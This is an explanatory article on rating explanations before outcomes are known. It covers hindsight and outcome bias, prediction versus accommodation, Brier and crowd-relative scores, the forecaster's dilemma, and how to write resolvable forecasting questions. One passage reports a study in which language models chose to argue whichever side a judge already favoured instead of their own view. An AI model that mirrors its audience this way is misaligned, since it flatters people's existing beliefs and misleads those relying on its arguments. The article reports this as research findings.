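# Judging explanations before the outcome is known: forecasting questions, registered predictions and events after a model's training cutoff

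## Why explanations are judged before the answer is known

One way to test an explanation of a coming event is to have people rate it before anyone knows the outcome, then compare the ratings with what happened. This method addresses an old problem in judging explanations. Readers find it hard to tell whether they like an explanation because it is right or because it repeats what they already believed.

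Suppose two governments signed a ceasefire in February, and the question is whether it will still be in force on 30 April. On 3 March a reader compares two well-written explanations, one for why the truce will hold and one for why it will collapse. In the first, both armies are short of ammunition and a neighbouring state is paying for monitors. In the second, a militia that never signed controls one of the border crossings, and an April election favours whichever candidate looks toughest. She has to decide which explanation is better, and the score she gives each one is an advance rating, meaning a score given before the outcome is known. She has little to go on except the argument itself and her existing expectations about the war, which may bias her towards one explanation.

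On 1 May she could do the same job with far more confidence, and her rating would be worth less.

### What knowing the outcome does to a rating

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports an experiment in which students read a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know. One passage covered the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and included facts that favoured each side. The students gave probabilities for four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. The "Before" group read only the passage. Each of the four "After" groups also read a sentence that presented a different ending as the real one, so three of these groups were given a false ending.

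The Before group gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The Before group gave a Gurkha victory 21.3%, while students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across four events. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in every comparison, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This is hindsight bias. Once people learn how something turned out, they think it was more likely than they would have thought beforehand, mostly without noticing the change. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) classes it as a form of overconfidence, because people who find the past unsurprising underestimate how much they have to learn.

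Another result of the same experiment matters more for grading explanations. The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among students who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. An explanation is largely a choice of which facts to rely on, so an essay that relied on this fact would have seemed shrewder to readers who believed the British had won than to readers who believed the Gurkhas had won.

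Asking people to set the outcome aside hardly helped. In a second experiment, students were asked to answer as they would have done had they not known the ending, but they still gave that ending a probability 9.2 points too high. When students instead guessed what other, uninformed students had answered, the excess was 8.7 points. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated the probabilities of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had occurred, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Readers' judgments of an explanation therefore need to be recorded before the outcome is known, not recalled afterwards.

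Attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results, so the size of hindsight bias is less certain than it looks from these numbers. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated that experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; their pooled estimate was 0.12. Hindsight bias alone is therefore only a moderately strong reason to hide the answer.

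Outcome bias is a separate effect, and the evidence for it is firmer. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people rate a decision lower when it turns out badly, even if they know how likely that was. In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points.

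A later experiment in the same paper used gambles, which give readers less reason to suspect that the decision maker knew something they didn't. A man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he chose the gamble. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

Most people seem to reject this bias in principle but show it anyway. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment, seven said outcomes should not count, yet those seven still showed the bias. That is a tiny group, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap between ratings after success and after failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and it was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should be ignored.

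Hindsight bias affects how likely an event seems to have been, while outcome bias affects the grade people give even when they are told the likelihood. Neither experiment had people grade written explanations. *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others* comes closer. Its participants rated how reasonable another person's judgment was while knowing whether the conclusion was factually correct, and that knowledge biased their ratings. Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016?* suggests that outcome bias lay behind some of the criticism of the poll analyst Nate Silver, whose model had given Donald Trump a roughly 30% chance of winning the election.

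Outcomes are still useful as evidence. Baron and Hershey note that a bad result can reveal that the decision maker had poor information, and that the results of many similar decisions teach people the odds. One death in surgery is weak evidence about a physician's judgment, but the record of several hundred operations is much better evidence. Advance rating relies on the same distinction between one outcome and many. Readers grade each explanation without knowing the outcome, and the outcomes of many questions later show how well they graded.

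### Predicting a fact and fitting one

Writers have a problem too, because someone who explains the ceasefire on 1 May can pick her reasons to suit the result. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether that makes an explanation worse. Their debate, called prediction versus accommodation, is about whether a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when its author built the theory to fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were fit to impress "the ignorant vulgar".

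A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows why many people side with Whewell. One man watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another man predicts all 100 tosses before the first one, including heads on the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. Their theories of the sequence are identical, but almost anyone would rather bet on the second man's prediction. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is $(1/2)^{99}$, so it is far easier to believe that he has a reliable method, even a strange one.

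Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more workaday reason. Real data contain noise. A theory with enough adjustable parts can follow every wiggle in the data it was built on, noise included, and it will then do badly on new data. This is overfitting. Their argument draws on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate the predictive accuracy of a model $M$:

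$$\log \Pr(\text{Data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

Here $L(M)$ is the version of the model that fits the data best, and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term rises as the fit improves. The second subtracts one for each parameter, so an extra parameter increases the total only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one.

Hitchcock and Sober compare two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds her theory on the first part of a data set, then accurately predicts the rest. Annie builds hers after seeing all the data. If anyone can inspect both theories and compute their scores, it does not matter who predicted what. But an observer who cannot see the theories, or how the scientists built them, can take Penny's success as evidence that she did not overfit. On this view, accommodation is a defective method only when nothing in it guards against overfitting.

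For a prose explanation of a ceasefire, it matters whether the writer knew the outcome, because nobody can count the explanation's adjustable parameters and subtract a penalty for them. A writer who knows that the truce collapsed can choose details about the militia, the election and a bad harvest to fit that collapse. A writer working in March, before the collapse, could not fit the explanation to it.

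John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and that these grounds support the hypothesis, while a mere guess gains nothing from having come first. He may well be right about what supports a hypothesis, but judging explanations in advance can still be useful. Hitchcock and Sober also treat timing only as a clue to something else, and readers of an explanation often can't check the grounds for themselves. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2021) goes further than Keynes and argues that accommodation is better in one respect, because data that a theorist accommodated are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated than data he predicted. This may be because someone who has staked his reputation on a result has a motive to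 make the data fit it.

### Four dates and a score

A practical answer to Dellsén's worry is to have someone other than the writer give the verdict. Before anyone writes, the organisers of the test fix the resolution criteria, which define each possible answer and name the source used to decide between them. For the ceasefire, the source might be a particular monitoring mission's report for 30 April. The official settling of the question is called its resolution.

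A writer finishes the explanation on one date, a reader rates it on another, and the question resolves on a third. When people do the writing and rating, both must happen before the resolution. For example, someone might write an explanation on 1 March and someone else rate it on 3 March, for a question that resolves on 30 April. If a language model does the writing or rating, its training cutoff also matters, because its training data is supposed to contain nothing from after that date. A model used in March had its cutoff earlier still, so the cutoff necessarily precedes the resolution. Unlike people who already know the outcome, a model can also write or rate explanations after the question resolves. A researcher can ask it in June about the April ceasefire, provided that its cutoff came before the outcome and no later news reaches it by another route, such as a search tool.

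Explanations have to be rated before news of the outcome arrives, which can happen before the question officially resolves. If heavy shelling resumes on 10 April and the question resolves on 30 April, a rating made on 20 April comes before resolution but is still made in hindsight.

A temporal holdout is a test whose answers do not yet exist, or are unknown to the writer and rater, when explanations are written and rated. Researchers have three main sources of such answers. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets pose questions about elections, wars and prices, with rules for deciding the answers. Scientists can register predictions of research results before the results exist. Events after a model's training cutoff can also serve as unknowns for that model, even if they have been widely reported.

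The usual measure for comparing a forecast with the outcome is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the hopeful explanation of the ceasefire comes with a 70% probability that the ceasefire will hold. If it collapses, the score is $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$. If it holds, the score is $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

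Because the difference is squared, a forecaster who exaggerates her confidence should expect a worse score. If she believes an event has a 70% chance, she expects a score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$ if she states that figure, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

The Brier score applies to the probability rather than the explanation, so the test checks whether explanations that readers rated highly in advance tend to accompany forecasts with low Brier scores. A single ceasefire cannot show this, because even when a 70% chance of holding is correct, the ceasefire will collapse three times in ten.

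### Tests with an answer key

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many experiments use questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) gave people 15 financial problems, such as whether actively managed funds earn more for investors after fees than passive ones. Participants chose answers and recorded over 6,900 spoken explanations of their reasoning. Other participants answered the same problems, then learned one speaker's choice, with or without the explanation, and could change their answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.4% to 59.5% among those who learned only the choice, and from 55.2% to 62.7% among those who also heard the explanation.

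The whole gain came from people who had started out wrong. When their speaker was right, 55.8% of them switched after hearing the explanation, compared with 42.8% after seeing only the speaker's choice. Explanations did not stop errors from spreading, since people who started out right and had a speaker who was wrong gave up their correct answer about 23% of the time in either condition.

An answer key makes this kind of detail possible within weeks, and it is probably the better method for questions that have one. But some questions, such as the one about the ceasefire in March, have no key. Graeber and colleagues needed problems with an objectively correct answer or a consensus among financial economists. Where the key is a consensus, an explanation that repeats the experts' belief counts as correct even if the experts are wrong.

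Another reason for caution in applying the result to arguments about a war is that speakers in the financial tasks earned more when listeners got the answer right. Explanations of correct answers in those tasks were markedly richer (more detailed, better organised), and richness was the strongest predictor of whether listeners followed a speaker, which served the listeners well. Graeber and colleagues warn that the link between richness and truth could weaken or even reverse where people have an incentive to persuade or a stake in what they believe, and they give political conspiracy theories as an example of explanations that are often very rich. Arguments about a war attract writers and readers with those same incentives and stakes.

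## What advance judging removes and what it leaves

A reader's rating of the ceasefire explanations on 3 March could agree with the outcome on 30 April because the same fact influenced both. Both armies are short of ammunition, which makes the truce likelier to hold. Newspapers report the shortage, so the reader expects the truce to hold before she opens either explanation. The hopeful explanation is based on the same reports. She rates it highly, partly for its argument and partly because she already agreed with its conclusion. When the truce holds, her rating appears to show good judgment.

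The shortage connects her rating to the outcome in two ways. It shapes the explanation, which she recognises as good. It also shapes audience expectation (what readers already believe about a question before they read the explanation), and that expectation raises her rating. Only the first is evidence that she can judge explanations, and nobody can tell from the rating and the outcome alone which one mattered.

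Hiding the outcome stops it from influencing the writer or the reader. Readers' expectations can still link their judgments of an explanation to the outcome. This link is stronger among well-informed readers, whose expectations are usually right, so recruiting expert readers makes this problem worse.

Even when explanations are judged before the outcome is known, a writer can still appeal to the judge with a mirroring explanation, one that argues for whatever its audience already expects. Language models tend to do this when they can choose a side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) first recorded four models' views on 145 questions of morals and opinion. It then described to each model a judge whose character suggested the opposite view, and asked which side the model would like to argue. The models tended to pick the judge's side over their own.

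### How much readers favour what they already believe

Readers favor arguments they agree with. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge found that people reading about gun control and affirmative action gave higher strength ratings to arguments that matched their own attitudes. They also argued back against opposing arguments and accepted supporting ones uncritically.

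Later experiments compared the effects of agreement and argument quality on people's ratings of arguments. In one, reported by Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, people rated how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US, and then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. Some arguments offered strong evidence, while others relied on fallacies such as circular reasoning. Agreement with the reader's belief affected the ratings about 2.5 times as much as the quality of the argument did.

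*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a series of three such experiments by Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann. The researchers wrote pairs of muddled arguments from essentially the same sentences, in a different order and with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning readers preferred the version with the left-leaning conclusion, and right-leaning readers preferred the other. Since the evidence was the same in both, the readers' beliefs must account for most of the difference in their preferences.

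Hedrih says that belief matters roughly three times as much as quality. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann claim only that belief matters at least as much as quality. Their more cautious claim is the better one to remember, because the ratio depends on how bad the bad arguments are and how firmly the readers disagree. Abortion and gun control provoke stronger feelings than most forecasting questions.

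In Koehler's (1993) *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, even advanced science students and practising scientists rated the quality of research reports higher when the reports agreed with what they already thought. In Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 people said what they expected a study to find before they read it. Those whose expectations were confirmed rated the study's methods higher.

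*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* explains that it often makes sense for readers to check a new claim against their existing beliefs, if those beliefs rest on plenty of reliable sources. Someone who has studied forty ceasefires should be suspicious of an argument with an improbable conclusion. But her rating then partly reflects what she already knew about ceasefires, and a test of explanations needs to separate that from what she found in the explanation itself.

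### A hundred questions

Suppose a writer mirrors a crowd of forecasters by always favouring the same side, and the crowd gives that side an 80% chance on each of 100 questions. If the crowd is calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, the writer will be right on about 80 questions and wrong on about 20.

The mirroring writer looks up the crowd's favourite, argues for it and states a probability of 80%. He is right 80 times. His average Brier score is

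$$\frac{80 \times (0.8-1)^2 + 20 \times (0.8-0)^2}{100} = 0.16$$

which is comfortably better than the 0.25 he would get by always answering 50%. Readers who share the crowd's expectations will tend to like his explanations, and four out of five of the explanations they like will turn out right. On paper, both he and his readers have done well, though he has added nothing to what the crowd knew and they may have ignored his arguments altogether.

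Now take an analyst who picks the right side on 76 of the 80 expected outcomes and on 14 of the 20 surprises. She agrees with the crowd on 82 questions (the 76, plus the six surprises she missed) and is right on 93% of them. She disagrees with it on 18 questions and is right on 14, or 78%. If she states those percentages as her probabilities, her Brier score is

$$\frac{76(0.073)^2 + 6(0.927)^2 + 14(0.222)^2 + 4(0.778)^2}{100} \approx 0.087$$

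The analyst beats the mirroring writer by only 90 correct answers to 80. The crowd-relative score separates them more sharply. It is the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's on the same question, so a score above zero means the forecaster did better than the crowd. The mirroring writer scores exactly 0 and the analyst about 0.073.

A little algebra shows why the subtraction works. If an event has a true chance $p$ and a forecaster states $f$, her expected Brier score is $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The second term is the part due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The crowd, stating $q$, faces the same term, so it cancels and leaves an expected crowd-relative score of

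$$(q-p)^2 - (f-p)^2$$

The score therefore measures how much closer the forecaster came to the true chance than the crowd did. Anyone who copies the crowd has $f = q$ and gets zero on every question, easy or hard. To do better, a forecaster has to know something about where the crowd is wrong. About four-fifths of the analyst's advantage comes from the 18 questions on which she disagreed with the crowd.

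In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply this score to 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Every forecast came with a written explanation. For the crowd forecast, the researchers used the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question by different people. Of the forecasts, 43% beat that median, 9% tied with it and 48% did worse. The average score was −0.04, so forecasters would on average have done slightly better by copying the median.

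The score depends on the quality of the crowd's forecasts. Eleven earlier forecasts can be out of date, and somebody who posts an hour after important news will beat them without much insight. The readers who rate the explanations may also know more than the forecasters in the crowd, in which case a writer can earn a positive score just by repeating what those readers already believe.

### Why the surprises alone make a bad test

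If everyone were graded only on the 20 surprises, first place would go to a contrarian who argues against the crowd every time and gives 80% to whichever side it thinks unlikely. Discarding the 80 expected outcomes would, however, remove the successes the mirroring writer gets just by copying the crowd. He would get every remaining question wrong, as he deserves.

| Writer | Right, all 100 questions | Brier score, all 100 | Crowd-relative score, all 100 | Right, 20 surprises | Brier score, 20 surprises |
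|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring writer | 80 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Analyst | 90 | 0.087 | 0.073 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Contrarian | 20 | 0.52 | −0.36 | 20 | 0.04 |

On the surprises the contrarian is perfect and beats the analyst easily. Over all 100 questions he is much worse than a coin.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named this problem and demonstrated it with a simulation. They drew 10,000 outcomes from bell curves whose centre varied from case to case. An honest forecaster knew each centre and stated it. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5. Across all the cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the honest forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. When they kept only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, at 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the honest forecaster.

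The paper also gives a general reason, from a result by Gneiting and Ranjan. Suppose a judge weights each score by $w(y)$, a number that depends on the outcome $y$, and a forecaster's honest beliefs are $g(y)$. Her best strategy is then to report

$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}$$

instead of $g(y)$. For a yes-or-no question the integral becomes a sum. Say she gives the surprise a 20% chance. If only surprises count, the weight is 1 for the surprise and 0 for the expected result, and her best report is $0.2/0.2 = 1$. She should claim to be certain of something she thinks unlikely.

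The public often judges forecasters only after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. No trial follows when there is no earthquake, so a seismologist who expects to be judged this way does best to warn constantly.

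Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, go further and argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event is a sign of poor judgment overall. Someone who takes all the available information into account will rarely predict an extreme, while someone who raves about every new product will predict many and occasionally be right. Two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts fitted the argument, according to the paper's abstract. The argument is about averages, and the analyst in the example is an exception, since she called 14 of the 20 surprises and was also the best forecaster. Her full record is needed to see that she was the best, because the 20 surprises are only part of it.

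The dilemma depends on how predictable the events are. In the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the honest forecaster won even on extreme outcomes when the signal was strong enough. For wars and elections, the signal is probably relatively weak.

Selecting questions by the forecast avoids the problem. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates this with a supermarket that predicts sales of each item. For the items that sold nothing on a given day, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's predictions will seem too high, because no forecast of sales can be below zero. A fair check is to take all the items with a forecast of ten and see whether they sold ten on average. Similarly, an organiser can fairly single out the questions on which a writer disagreed with the crowd, because she can list them before any of them resolve. The analyst was right on 78%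 of 18 such questions, and the contrarian was right on 20% of 100.

### Measuring expectation

The most direct remedy is to ask readers what they believe before they read anything. The organiser can then compare ratings from readers who expected the same thing. However, the question may change the rating by suggesting to readers that their own opinion should count. Deans-Browne and Singmann tested this by having half of their participants rate the arguments first and state their beliefs afterwards. According to Hedrih, the order made no apparent difference. Asking afterwards has a drawback here, because the explanation may already have changed the belief.

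Forecasting tournaments can often get this record without collecting extra data. In the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, the people who rated rationales had already made forecasts on the same questions.

Another option is to measure expectations in a separate group who never see the explanations. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues did this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), using 200 answers to everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. One group had rated each answer's plausibility on a five-point scale without an argument. Others rated the same answers alongside an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both, all written by the language model GPT-4o.

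The starting rating strongly predicted how the rating later changed. In a regression, each extra point at the start was associated with roughly half a point less upward movement. Some of this pattern would appear regardless of the arguments, since an answer near the top of the scale has little room to rise and a rating that was high by luck will tend to fall. An organiser who ignored the starting rating would mistake some of this movement for the effect of the arguments. A separate group gives only an average expectation, which may be far from that of any particular reader.

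Averages cause the same difficulty for a third remedy, choosing questions on which the crowd's forecast is near 50%. A writer who mirrors the crowd has no favourite to copy on such questions, and the choice is legitimate because it depends on the forecast and not on the outcome. But a crowd forecast of 50% may come from people who are all unsure, or from two equal camps who are each certain. In the second case every reader still has a strong expectation that will shape her rating, so organisers need to check the spread of individual forecasts. They also lose a lot of material, including explanations that are wrong in interesting ways about near-certain events. The questions they keep are the ones on which chance has the most influence, since $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half.

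### Commissioning both sides

Organisers can also have writers argue for each side of every question and assign the sides at random. A writer then can't get higher ratings by picking the side her audience prefers. But readers can still prefer the expected side, and on the 100 questions above, a reader who always does will be right 80 times. The benefit is that the organiser can compare explanations for equally likely outcomes. Among the 100 that argue for an 80% side, the organiser can check whether the highly rated ones are right more than 80% of the time.

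*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that allows this kind of comparison, although it used claims whose answers were already known. In it, 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, judged whether claims about the disease were true. Each person recorded an answer and then questioned either two AI debaters on opposite sides or a single AI adviser whose side was chosen at random.

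When the adviser argued against the reader's first answer, the reader switched to the correct answer 74.7% of the time if the adviser was right, and gave up a correct answer 50.7% of the time if the adviser was wrong. Readers in both groups initially disagreed with the adviser, so the 24-point gap roughly measures how much being right helped an argument. The measure is only rough because people who start out wrong may also be less sure of themselves. The comparison requires both a record of first answers and randomly assigned sides.

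Hearing both sides helped these readers. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two debaters and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern in a study of 507 people using obscure scientific topics. They had about half the participants start with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with one adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

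Balancing beliefs was most revealing when language models were the judges. Researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief. With the true belief, it picked the right answer 91% of the time before the debate and 93% afterwards, compared with 13% and 8% with the false belief. A panel made up only of judges with true beliefs would have looked very accurate, but the debates would have contributed almost nothing to that accuracy. Some other models given false beliefs did a little better after the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from 4% to 20%.

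Commissioning arguments for both sides doubles the writing and makes some writers argue for things they don't believe. It is hard to say which way that biases the ratings. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the model acting as judge found debaters more persuasive when they argued for their own view. But in side-by-side comparisons of single arguments, another model rated those that went against the debater's view as better written. When debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second. Organisers can avoid this bias by having both debaters write at the same time.

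Presenting two arguments together can also shift people's ratings. Palta and colleagues found that arguments against an answer moved ratings more than arguments for it. In one of their two question sets, an argument against the correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points. An argument for the correct answer also lowered it, by 0.26, perhaps because defending something obvious makes people wonder why it needs defending. When people saw both arguments, correct answers lost 0.75 points and incorrect ones gained 0.05. Readers who see both sides may therefore give ratings closer to the middle, which lowers the rating of even a good explanation of a likely event.

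### Subtracting expectation from the ratings

Once the organiser has a measure of expectation, she can remove its influence with a partial correlation. Let $R$ be the advance rating of an explanation, $E$ the probability that the audience gave beforehand to the side it argues for, and $Y$ the result, which is 1 if that side came true and 0 if it did not. The correlation between $R$ and $Y$ after taking out what each shares with $E$ is

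$$r_{RY\cdot E} = \frac{r_{RY} - r_{RE}\,r_{EY}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RE}^2)(1-r_{EY}^2)}}$$

Suppose writers have argued both sides of the 100 questions, which makes 200 explanations. Half argue for a side with an 80% chance and half for a side with a 20% chance, and $E$ then correlates with $Y$ at 0.6. Suppose ratings also correlate with expectation at 0.7. If that is the only way the ratings track the results, they will correlate with the results at $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. The formula then gives a partial correlation of zero, although 0.42 published alone would look like proof that readers can spot a good explanation. If the raw correlation were 0.50 instead, the partial correlation, which is the figure relevant to the readers' skill, would be 0.14.

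The formula subtracts too little when expectation is measured poorly. A hurried question about beliefs yields a noisy answer, and noise weakens both of the correlations that involve $E$. If 30% of the variation in the recorded expectations is noise, the readers who went by expectation alone will show a partial correlation of about 0.18. That is larger than the 0.14 for readers who have some real skill and whose expectations are measured perfectly. A small positive partial correlation is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the organiser knows how reliable her measure of expectation is.

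Subtracting what the audience already expected can also remove too much. Suppose an explanation correctly says that the truce will last because of the ammunition shortage, and the audience also expects it to last, but for a bad reason. The writer gets little credit for the better reason. The crowd-relative score has the same limitation. If the crowd's forecast is 80%, a forecaster who reaches 80% through weeks of careful work gets the same zero as one who copied the number from a website. Both measures show only what someone added to existing expectations, so a low value on either is weak evidence that the explanation was bad. An organiser who wants to distinguish the two forecasters needs questions on which their reasons lead to different answers.

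### When an explanation changes the event

All of these remedies assume that the explanation has no effect on what happens. That assumption is safe for a rating exercise among students, but much less safe for a column in a national newspaper. Suppose a columnist writes that a truce will collapse because a militia controls one of the border crossings. The neighbouring state might then send monitors to that crossing and save the truce. Or both armies might believe the prediction, move their guns forward and start the fighting it described.

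Marketing researchers have studied the problem under the name of influential forecasting, as Lerch and colleagues mention in a footnote. A demand forecast, for example, can affect which products a company develops or advertises, and so affect demand.

Rating an explanation in advance doesn't stop it from influencing the outcome. This influence may even make the ratings look better than they are. Explanations that readers admire are the most likely to spread, and if officials act on them, they will come true more often, whether or not they were right when written. Where people are likely to react by preventing the event, the best warnings will look wrong. Subtracting the crowd's earlier forecast removes neither effect, since the crowd made its forecast before the explanation had any influence.

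Organisers can keep the explanations private until the question resolves, or choose events that readers can't influence. Either choice excludes much of the most influential commentary, because its authors write to change what people do.

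## Turning an explanation into questions that can be settled

A writer can explain why a ceasefire will hold without saying what would count as holding. Suppose two patrols exchange fire on 12 April, a soldier dies, and both governments call it an accident. Readers will disagree about whether the ceasefire has held. They can still rate the explanation, but nobody can check their ratings until someone settles that. An organiser therefore has to turn the explanation into a question with a definite answer before anyone knows whose rating the wording will favour.

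### The parts of a question

A forecasting question needs at least five parts: an event, a deadline, a source for the answer, a rule for edge cases, and a rule for voiding the question (cancelling it without an answer). Question writers can easily leave some of these out because the headline usually seems clear enough.

The question "Will the six-party talks resume?" is ambiguous. The talks were negotiations over North Korea's nuclear weapons programme among North Korea, South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. They last took place in 2008, according to Good Judgment Open's *Will six party talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons program resume* (2015). The geopolitical tournament of 2011 to 2015 included more than one question about them. Moore, Swift and colleagues list a version, opened in September 2011, about whether the talks would "formally resume in 2011". That headline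 leaves unclear whether the talks would count as resumed if only five of the six governments met, or if all six sent junior officials to discuss an agenda.

Karvetski and colleagues print rules from a later version, on whether the talks would resume before 1 January 2014. Representatives of all six governments had to meet simultaneously, at an event officially described as a resumption of the talks. The rules define "before" as up to 23:59:59 Eastern Time on the previous day. Otherwise people could have argued about a meeting in Beijing on the morning of 1 January, when it was still 31 December in Washington. The question applied only if the United States did not first announce that it would delay giving South Korea wartime command of its own military until after 1 December 2015.

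The ceasefire question needs the same parts:

| Part | Six-party talks | Ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| Event | All six governments meet simultaneously | No attack by either army kills more than five people in a day |
| Deadline | End of 31 December 2013, Eastern Time | Midnight on 30 April, local time |
| Source | An official description of the meeting as a resumption | The monitoring mission's report for 30 April |
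| Edge cases | The condition must be met before the talks resume | Attacks by the militia that never signed do not count |
| Voiding | By the usual convention, void if the condition fails | Void if the mission publishes no report by 31 May |

Some of the ceasefire rules are arbitrary. The threshold of five deaths could just as reasonably be four or ten, and a writer may object that her explanation was about the militia all along. She should raise that objection in March, when changing the rule wouldn't favour anyone.

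An organiser also needs to know when the news broke to find ratings that readers gave afterwards. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of the prediction market Polymarket, dates each event by the first web report that meets the market's rule.

### How the wording fails

Some questions fail because they depend on a word that people understand differently. In 2025, traders on Polymarket bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it had no tie or that the pieces didn't match (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). The final ruling was "no".

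A definition is only useful if someone can observe what it describes. After American special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that the raid did not count as an invasion. Quartz reports that the contract required a military offensive "intended to establish control" over some part of the country. President Trump had said that the United States would "run" Venezuela, so traders argued about what he intended.

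Other questions cannot be settled because the named source does not have the necessary data. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports three such cases among 100 machine-written questions that a forecaster checked. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figure for the other two.

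An outcome can also be only partly true. When Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners at the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, Polymarket's system could mark only one outcome as true, according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025). In a more serious case, traders bet on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Israel agreed a truce with the Lebanese government instead, and traders disagreed about whether it covered Hezbollah. One man who had bet $567 against a deal lost when 87% of the votes in the dispute went the other way, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*.

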